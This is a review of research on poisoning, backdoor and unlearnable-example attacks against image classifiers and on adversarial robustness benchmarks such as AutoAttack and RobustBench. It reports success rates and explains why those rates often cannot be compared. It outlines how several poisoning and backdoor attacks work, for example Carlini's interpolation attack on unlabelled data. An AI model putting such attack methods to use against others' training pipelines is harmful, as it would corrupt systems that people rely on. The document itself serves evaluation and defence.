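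The bias runs the other way for attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there, because a new box around a real but unlabelled person would count as a success for the attacker. Results also depend on which set of labels a paper used. Zimmermann and colleagues got differences of one to two and a half mAP points just by switching between two careful sets of labels for the same pictures, so a gap of that size between attacks in two papers may have nothing to do with the attacks. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by running the detector on each picture with and without the attack and counting the boxes that change, since that count doesn't depend on COCO's labels.

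## Poisoning experiments on CIFAR and SVHN

The drop from 92% to 1.33% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for one single-image attack was typical of their results. All four well-known attacks they re-created on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 69% of the time in roughly their original settings. In the team's common test, each succeeded on average less than 3% of the time against networks trained from scratch. Most of the experimental details that produced this gap have little to do with what an attacker wants or controls.

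### Why the early success rates could not be compared

The Feature Collision and Convex Polytope attacks are designed to make a network mislabel a single target image. Feature Collision alters training images so that the network represents them internally in almost the same way as the target. The altered images keep their original label, so the network tends to give the target that label too. Convex Polytope surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several altered images instead of matching it exactly.

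Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor make the network respond to a small patch. Clean Label Backdoor makes the training images harder to recognise and adds the patch, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Hidden Trigger Backdoor alters images so that the network represents them as if they carried the patch, although the patch isn't visible.

The original tests of these attacks had little in common. The Feature Collision test used a variant of AlexNet, an old network that classifies only about 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in that setting. It set no fixed limit on the alterations, and in one re-created example the attack left a cat unrecognisable. The Convex Polytope test allowed changes of up to 25.5/255, about three times the later standard, and used only 50 training images per class. Both tests trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images before introducing the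 altered ones, so the attacker interfered only with the last stage of training.

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one detail at a time and measured each attack again. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Setting | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, re-created | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Ordinary training recipe | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
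| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| First round of training on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Black-box victim | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

The "ordinary training recipe" rescales the pixel values and randomly flips and crops the images, so the network rarely trains on the identical image twice. Nearly everyone who trains an image classifier does this, and it weakened all four attacks.

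The other changes affected the attacks very differently. Using a ResNet-18 made no difference to Convex Polytope, whose original test already used one, but it nearly eliminated Feature Collision's success. Training first on CIFAR-100 raised Convex Polytope's success to 100%. A researcher could therefore make either attack look better by choosing the setting, and could easily do so unintentionally.

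Some smaller checks matter for attacks outside the laboratory. Flipping the target image from left to right cut Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. A camera never takes the same picture of a car twice, so an attack that fails on a mirror image is unlikely to make a model misclassify a real car. Hidden Trigger Backdoor succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch but only 20% with a 3-by-3 one. Clean Label Backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used Hidden Trigger Backdoor's patch pattern.

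The original papers also used fixed pairs of classes, such as altering images of frogs to get an airplane mislabelled. This choice did not inflate the attacks' success rates. Feature Collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair, compared with 92% on random pairs.

### The common test and its results

The common test has a version for transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a network already trained on other data. The network has been trained on CIFAR-100, and the developer trains only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which the attacker has altered. In the white-box case, the attacker has a copy of the developer's network. In the black-box case, the developer's network differs from the attacker's, and the score is the average over two such developer networks.

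In the other version, the attacker prepares 500 images on a ResNet-18, and the developer trains a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11 from scratch. All attacks use the same randomly chosen targets and the 8/255 limit, and backdoor patches can be at most 5 by 5 pixels.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added two newer attacks that each target a single image. Bullseye Polytope refines Convex Polytope by trying to put the target in the middle of the altered images. Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them changes the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The table gives success rates in percent.

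| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10, scratch, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, scratch, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10, scratch, VGG11 | Tiny ImageNet, transfer, white-box | Tiny ImageNet, transfer, black-box | Tiny ImageNet, scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
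| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 45 | 25 | 8 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope's drop from 85% to 8.5% shows how much it depends on the attacker knowing the network. The attack arranges the images around the target in one network's representation, and another network represents the same images differently. The white-box case is still plausible, because many developers download the same few public networks and an attacker may guess which one.

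The black-box scores on CIFAR-10, from 6.5% to 9.5%, are too close together to rank the attacks. Some of the successes may also be chance errors, since the two black-box networks misclassify 20% to 25% of ordinary test images after this kind of training. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 2.5% of random targets would get the attacker's label without any poisoning. The same calculation gives roughly 0.7% for networks trained from scratch, which matches Convex Polytope's average score in that setting.

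Witches' Brew is the only attack that clearly worked on CIFAR-10 when the developer trained from scratch. It succeeded 45% of the time when the developer used the same type of network as the attacker, but with different starting values. On the other two types of network, its success rate averaged 16.5%.

Black-box attacks can succeed more often than these low scores suggest. The team also ran the transfer test with 250 altered images, a tenth of the training data, instead of 25. Feature Collision then succeeded 93% of the time in the white-box case and 17% in the black-box case. When the attacker prepared the images on several networks at once, the black-box figure rose to 69%.

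To see whether an attacker could get that many images into a dataset, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled one large source might therefore just be able to poison the 10% of a class that the standard test allows, but not much more.

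### Which attacks changed places on Tiny ImageNet

The Tiny ImageNet tests follow the same plan with 250 altered images, which the attacker prepares on a VGG16. In the white-box transfer test, Convex Polytope scored higher than Feature Collision on CIFAR-10, 33% to 22%, but Feature Collision scored higher on Tiny ImageNet, 49% to 14%. An appendix to the paper gives lower CIFAR-10 scores, 24% for Convex Polytope and 16% for Feature Collision.

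Bullseye Polytope's score changed the most between datasets. Against networks trained from scratch, it rose from almost zero on CIFAR-10 to 44% on Tiny ImageNet, where Witches' Brew scored 32%. The team ran only 25 trials of the Tiny ImageNet test, so each of these two scores has a standard error of nearly 10 points and their order could be due to chance. Bullseye Polytope's rise is far too large to be due to chance. Part of the rise might have come from the choice of victim, since the Tiny ImageNet test uses the same type of network for attacker and developer, but Bullseye Polytope scored only 3% on CIFAR-10 even with matching networks.

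The paper reports a black-box score of 2% for Feature Collision on Tiny ImageNet, but the benchmark's results page, which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain, lists 32%. The 32% is probably a typing error, because the paper repeats the 2% in an appendix.

### Newer attacks and a newer defence

The benchmark dates from 2020 and 2021, so its ranking is now history and says little about how strong today's attacks are.

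Reported success rates are much higher for newer clean-label backdoors. *Checkerboard* (2026) compares ten on CIFAR-10, each with 500 altered images, and reports rates from 23.12% to 100%. Five score between 90% and 96%, and the paper's own method scores 100%. But the paper tests each of the nine older methods in its originally published setting, and the new method may change pixels by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the common test. One method's score also covers only images from a single class. The paper acknowledges that it does not rank the methods under equal limits, so the problem that Schwarzschild and colleagues described is still common.

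*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) applies one procedure throughout, but it uses 8,000 small greyscale images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Its results therefore can't replace the older figures for CIFAR-10.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 against three attacks from the common test: Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. An expert first confirms a few images as clean and a few as poisoned. A network trained on CIFAR-100 then measures how closely each remaining image resembles the two groups. The defence found at least 480 of the 500 altered images in every test and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

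Attack success after this cleaning was at most 5%. On its own, that is weak evidence that the defence works, because Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope never exceeded 3% on CIFAR-10 in the from-scratch tests of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which used no defence. The number of altered images found is stronger evidence. The defence needs some confirmed poison to start from, which is hard to get. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had changed but whose labels had not.

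### Poisoning images that nobody has labelled

An attacker may have more success poisoning data that gets less checking. In semi-supervised learning, a developer labels a few images and adds many unlabelled ones, often taken from the web. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those predictions. Developers use this method to avoid having people go through every image, so the unlabelled ones get less checking.

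Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited the way the network guesses labels. The attacker adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a labelled picture of the desired class into the target picture. The network labels the first images correctly, then gives each following image the same label because it looks similar to the one before, until it mislabels the target too. In the main experiments, the attacker must know the training method and at least one of the labelled images.

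Carlini tested MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, then the three most accurate methods for semi-supervised learning. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, he kept only 40 labels and treated the rest of the training images as unlabelled. STL-10 is a dataset of larger images made for semi-supervised learning. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded at each of three poisoning rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | SVHN: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | STL-10: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% |
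|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| UDA | 5, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 8 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker adds about 50 images to CIFAR-10, compared with the 500 altered images in the standard test. For SVHN, Carlini included the large set of extra digits, so the same rate means about 600 images. At the lowest rate, the attack worked about equally often on both datasets. At 0.5%, it succeeded in all 24 attempts on CIFAR-10 and in 19 of 24 on SVHN.

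Each entry covers only eight attempts, so one more success adds 12.5 percentage points, and small differences between entries are not meaningful. Carlini ran so few because one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a GPU. The overall pattern is more reliable. Across all three rates on SVHN, the attack succeeded in most attempts, with 22 of 24 on FixMatch and 14 of 24 on MixMatch.

FixMatch is also the more accurate method, and Carlini found that more accurate methods were generally easier to attack. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 0.2% poison, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on the three leading methods but rarely on four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini weakened the three leading methods by using a smaller network and less training, the attack's success rate fell along with their accuracy. He suspects that better methods learn more from the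 unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones. He thought it unlikely that he had simply designed the attack around the newer methods, because the attack is so simple.

But a more accurate network isn't always easier to poison. MixMatch is usually more accurate with 4,000 labels than with 40, because it relies less on guessed labels. Yet on CIFAR-10, the increase in labels reduced the attack's success rate against MixMatch from five in eight attempts to one in eight. The rate against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

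The attacker did worse without knowing any of the labelled images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, FixMatch gave the target the attacker's chosen label in four of eight attempts on CIFAR-10 and five of eight on SVHN. In the failed attempts, it gave the target a different wrong label.

To see whether the choice of pictures mattered, Carlini trained another 1,600 networks, one for each combination of 40 starting images and 40 targets. He shortened the training to save time, which lowered the average success rate to 51%. Some targets almost never took the wrong label, while others nearly always did. Success also depended on the desired label, with rates of 85% for "bird" and "cat" but only 25% for "horse". Carlini could not explain why some images were much easier to attack.

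### Easy and hard targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), revised in September 2026, looks for such an explanation in ordinary supervised learning. It is also the closest thing to a recent replication of the common test, because it runs Witches' Brew, Bullseye Polytope and Feature Collision again on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that an image is easy to poison if a network has trouble learning it in the first place. They trained clean networks several times, recorded the answer for each test image after every pass through the training data, and calculated how often it was right:

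$$\text{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{m,n}(x)=y\right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of training runs, $N$ the number of passes in each run, $f_{m,n}$ the network after pass $n$ of run $m$, and $y$ the true label of image $x$. EPA stands for "ergodic prediction accuracy". An image that every network classifies correctly from early in training onward has an EPA close to 1.

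The team picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. They attacked each image with Witches' Brew eight times for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 attacks. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images and 47.28% on the high-EPA ones, so an average over random airplanes mixes easier and harder targets.

Part of the gap exists because clean networks already misclassify some images. One low-EPA car had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never recognised it, and an attacker hardly needs poison to get it mislabelled. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, the clean network already gave the attacker's label, and the researchers left these out of part of their analysis. But a large gap remained in a transfer-learning test limited to images that every clean network classified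 correctly by the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the easy images and 49.8% of the hard ones, and Feature Collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%.

Poisoning more of the training set doesn't fully make up for a target image that is hard to attack. In a test with ten hard and ten easy targets, Witches' Brew succeeded on 72.5% of the hard ones when it altered 5% of the training set, and on 70% of the easy ones when it altered only 0.1%, or about 50 images.

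Even the hard airplanes were misclassified slightly more often than the average target on a ResNet-18 in the older benchmark (45%), although both experiments normally alter 1% of CIFAR-10. Hard images should lower the success rate, so the choice of targets can't explain this. Differences in training or attack setup are the more likely reason.

The researchers conclude that averages overstate how well attacks work in the attacker's worst case, and they recommend testing attacks on the images that are hardest to attack. Security engineers normally use "worst case" to mean worst for the defender, which here would be the images that are easiest to attack.

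A benchmark average can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on whether the attacker can choose the target. If someone wants a particular car to go unnoticed and that car is easy to recognise, the attack will probably do worse than the average suggests. An attacker who only wants the system to make an embarrassing or damaging mistake can pick an image that is easier to attack, and will succeed more often than the average. It also helps to be able to choose which wrong label the system assigns. For deer, the average success rate was 86% with the hardest label and 99% with the easiest.

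The researchers acknowledge that their score could help attackers find easy targets. They consider the added risk small because an attacker could already find such targets by trying many attacks, though with more effort. The score is also less useful for this than the results at the extremes suggest. Among 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. On Tiny ImageNet, the score did not consistently separate easy targets from hard ones, perhaps because each class has only 500 training images and the networks do not learn them well.

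### Data altered so that networks cannot learn from it

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies poisoning as a way to protect data. The owner of some photographs wants to post them online without helping a company train a network on them. Before posting them, the owner makes small changes to the photographs, within the usual 8/255 limit, hoping that any network trained on them will fail on unaltered pictures.

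The method changes images to make the network's error on them as small as possible during training, whereas adversarial examples are designed to raise the error. The network then has almost nothing left to correct, so it learns very little from what the pictures show.

When every training image was altered individually, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images fell from 96.02% to 8.22% on SVHN, from 94.77% to 19.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.96% to 14.81% on CIFAR-100. The SVHN result is worse than answering "1" every time, which would be right for almost 20% of the test images. Adding the same pattern to all images of a class lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 even further, to 3.95%.

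The effect nearly disappears if some of the data stays clean. Huang and colleagues varied how much of CIFAR-10 they altered and compared a network trained on all the images with one trained only on the clean ones.

| Share of CIFAR-10 altered | Accuracy, trained on all images | Accuracy, trained on the clean part only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
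| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Even with 80% of the images altered, the network reached 86.85% accuracy. This was slightly better than the network trained without the altered images, so including them still helped a little. A few people can't spoil a dataset by altering their photographs, but they may be able to protect themselves. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird class, the network failed to recognise birds but recognised the other classes about as well as before.

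The same happened with photographs of faces. A network trained on clean photographs of 10,525 people and altered photographs of 50 others recognised the 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for the rest. It could still judge fairly well whether two clean photographs of those 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces.

Newer methods may do more damage to mixed data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.16% accuracy for a network trained on a clean half of a dataset and 69.68% when unlearnable images were added. A developer who could identify the altered images would avoid this loss by deleting them.

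*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) offers an explanation for why such small changes have so large an effect. It found that several methods of this kind produce changes that are linearly separable, meaning that a very simple calculation on the added pattern alone can tell the classes apart. The pattern gives the network a shortcut to the right label, so it never has to learn what a ship or a frog looks like, and it fails on ordinary test images, which lack the pattern. The paper tested this explanation by generating simple separable patterns directly, and these had the same effect. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes a further explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

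If the network relies on a shortcut, training that makes the shortcut less useful should restore its accuracy. Huang and colleagues saw this with adversarial training, which adds the most harmful small changes to the training images. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 79%. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) compares several attacks under seven ways of training. Against one older attack, three of them left accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 13%, but another reached 85.67%. Against the paper's own attack, the highest accuracy was 43.24%.

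A network that already recognises objects also relies less on shortcuts. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on unlearnable images made with Huang and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10 it reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% after training on clean images, and on CIFAR-100 the protection made almost no difference (55.53% against 55.73%). As they replaced more of the trained layers with random ones, the unlearnable images became effective again.

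On SVHN, by contrast, the altered images still cut the same network's accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%. ImageNet contains photographs of objects and animals, so what the network had learned from it was probably less useful for reading digits.

Li and colleagues then designed a new method for networks already trained on other data. It links each added pattern to a wrong label during preparation, so that the pattern can override what the network recognises in the picture. Accuracy fell to 14.40% on CIFAR-10, 20.77% on CIFAR-100 and 14.37% on SVHN. But a company can change its training method at any time, and someone who has posted a protected photograph can't improve the copy the company has already collected.

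## Adversarial robustness measured on CIFAR and SVHN

Small changes to the test images are enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify all of them, even when its training data was not poisoned. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, includes one undefended network for comparison, a larger relative of ResNet-18. This network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none under a white-box attack with the usual budget of 8/255.

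Most work on adversarial robustness follows a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, credits that paper with making a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the standard test. The 2017 paper also established adversarial training as the main defence.

### How adversarial training works

The developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer each time. For every batch of training images, the developer:

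1. adds a small random change to each image, within the budget;
2. calculates, for each of the 3,072 numbers in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error;
3. moves every number a small step in the harmful direction, then pulls back any that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3, typically ten times with steps of 2/255;
5. adjusts the network so that it is more likely to give the altered image its correct label.

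In symbols, with $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers, $\delta$ for the change to the image and $L$ for the error, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack (steps 1 to 4) and the outer minimum is the training (step 5). Ten search steps only approximate the maximum, so the network is trained to resist the changes this search finds, in the hope that it will also resist others.

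Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. At that rate, the five-minute ResNet-18 run that Jordan describes would take 45 minutes. A ninefold increase is manageable on CIFAR-10 but much less so on larger images.

Madry and colleagues' own network keeps 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, with 87.14% clean accuracy.

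### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many researchers looked for defences that were stronger than adversarial training or needed less computation, and a good number reported success too early. Usually this was because the defence disrupted step 2 of the procedure above, where the attacker calculates a direction for each pixel value, called the gradient. Some defences make that calculation useless, for example by adding randomness or abrupt jumps, so the search fails even though harmful images still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

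Anish Athalye and colleagues described the problem in 2018 and, as Talluri recounts, broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break the 13 defences that Vassilev and colleagues mention. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

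Four of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard keep less than 2% robust accuracy, including one from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%. Another defence from the same conference, k-Winners-Take-All, scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger version of the same attacks. An attack designed for k-Winners-Take-All reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

Flawed tests can still make a defense look more robust than it is. In diffusion purification, an image generator cleans each image before the network classifies it. Talluri reports that the method's apparent robustness collapsed in 2025, when researchers calculated the gradients correctly and accounted for the randomness of the cleaning.

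Even without gradient masking, measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), an adversarially trained network has 60.12% robust accuracy against a one-step attack, 51.58% against 20 steps, 49.83% against 100 steps and 48.18% against AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

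AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two follow the gradient in small steps and differ in how they measure error. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that push the network closer to a mistake. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed against some networks that mask theirs. The experimenter has no settings to tune in any of the four, so a team testing its own defence is less likely to weaken the attack by accident.

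The guide to the leaderboard's software, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), gives a small demonstration with 50 test images and a network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The network classified 46 of the unaltered images correctly, but only 29 after an ordinary gradient attack. It classified 27 correctly after the first part of AutoAttack and 26 after the second. On the full test set, AutoAttack's four attacks together reduce the network's accuracy to 59.53%.

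The leaderboard accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules exclude diffusion purification, for instance, because it is random. The leaderboard therefore covers only defences that a fixed set of attacks can test fairly well.

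There are leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none for SVHN. The main CIFAR leaderboards use a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet leaderboard uses 4/255.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so RobustBench's organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each network by its lowest known score. MeanSparse, a small addition to an already trained network, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Under an attack adapted to it, it scores 73.10%, slightly below the same network without the addition. Its CIFAR-100 score on RobustBench drops similarly, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

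### The CIFAR-10 record

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from training on more images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* added unlabelled photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used an image generator to make 50 million CIFAR-like images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also used generated images but switched to a vision transformer, a network design that usually needs a lot of data. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in percent.

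| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Madry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 89.69 | 59.53 | 59.53 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
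| Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 | 74.97 |

Bartoldson and colleagues were first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and a paper from June still lists them first. The vision transformer scores higher but isn't on the leaderboard. Much of its lead came from longer training, since a network of the same size had reached 72.17% with a fifth as many passes through the data.

The June paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), reports an even higher score, 76.4%, for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new final layer. Wang tested on a quarter of the test images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, which he estimates raises scores by about half a point. Under the same conditions, the original network scored 74.1%. The new layer may well help, but the 76.4% isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

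### Why the ceiling is below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality and fitted a formula for the error:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips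 of 2024.

To find out where the remaining error comes from, the team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, which left it with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 each labelled all 2,629 altered images. The three people also rated their confidence and later labelled the unaltered versions.

The raters did 25% worse on average on the altered images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, the alteration had made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most raters saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a deer where there had been a horse. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

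A network that sees what people see would fail on such images except by luck. If it got everything else right, it would score

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 727}{10{,}000} = 92.73\%.$$

People would probably score a little lower, because individuals also misread some valid images. The team estimates average human accuracy at 90.46%, generously assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 altered images that the network got right. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the estimate doesn't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

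The researchers point out that the human estimate and the formula's limit are both about 90%. This agreement is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any trained network and the human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. Some of the 2,629 pictures were also hard to recognise before the attack. Wrong labels are too rare in CIFAR-10 to explain much of this.

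There is a case for some ceiling below 100%, whatever the exact number, because robust accuracy requires the same label for every image within the budget, and on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 8/255 is sometimes enough to turn one animal into another. But invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points the network lost. The network also misclassified 1,902 images in which the original object was still recognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

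### The clean accuracy given up for robustness

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Papers on defences rarely show by how much, because they don't report an undefended network's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for every network on the main leaderboards. The table gives average accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

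| Dataset and budget | Defended networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended network | Gap to the best | Gap to a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 99.50 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 96.08 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 91.00 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column better measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best undefended networks also differ from the adversarially trained ones in design, and some had far more training data. It is approximate, since Bunzel found an undefended score for exactly the same design in only about half the cases. For exact matches alone, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

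These averages include many old networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.10 points below the leaderboard's undefended one, and the vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues is above it. Both learned from millions of generated images, which would probably have helped an undefended network too. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is still 5.82 points below the best undefended network.

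Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that every mistake costs the same and that an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong. If the defended network gives up $\Delta$ points of clean accuracy and has robust accuracy $R$, it makes fewer mistakes overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

$$q = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + R}.$$

For the average defended CIFAR-10 network, with $\Delta = 7.59$ and $R = 53.44$, the threshold is about 12% of all images. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, compared with the leaderboard's undefended network, it is about 1.5%. Few systems face attacks on 12% of their images, so the older defences made sense only where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

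### SVHN is harder to train on

Ordinary networks classify SVHN's house numbers easily, but defended networks do no better on them than on CIFAR-10. In *CIFS* (2021), a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 40.60% robust accuracy on SVHN under AutoAttack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported 64.01% on SVHN using 50 million generated images, 2.92 points above the previous best. The same method and type of network scored 67.31% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. The neighbouring digits in SVHN's crops may be part of the reason defended networks do no better on it.

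Several teams also had trouble getting adversarial training to work on SVHN. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports "weak and inconsistent results" at 8/255 and uses 4/255 instead. According to *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021), training on SVHN fails if the attack is at full strength from the start, so its method raises the strength gradually from zero over the first five passes through the data. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses automatically chosen image distortions because they make training on SVHN more stable.

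The problem is worst for versions of adversarial training that save compute by taking one attack step instead of ten. *Make Some Noise* (2022) compares several of them on SVHN. The table gives averages over repeated runs, in percent.

| One-step method | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Clean accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.53 | 0.13 | 91.11 |
| RS-FGSM | 66.67 | 0.0 | 94.68 |
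| Grad Align | 67.27 | 24.7 | 42.62 |
| N-FGSM (the paper's own) | 66.9 | 40.5 | 88.89 |

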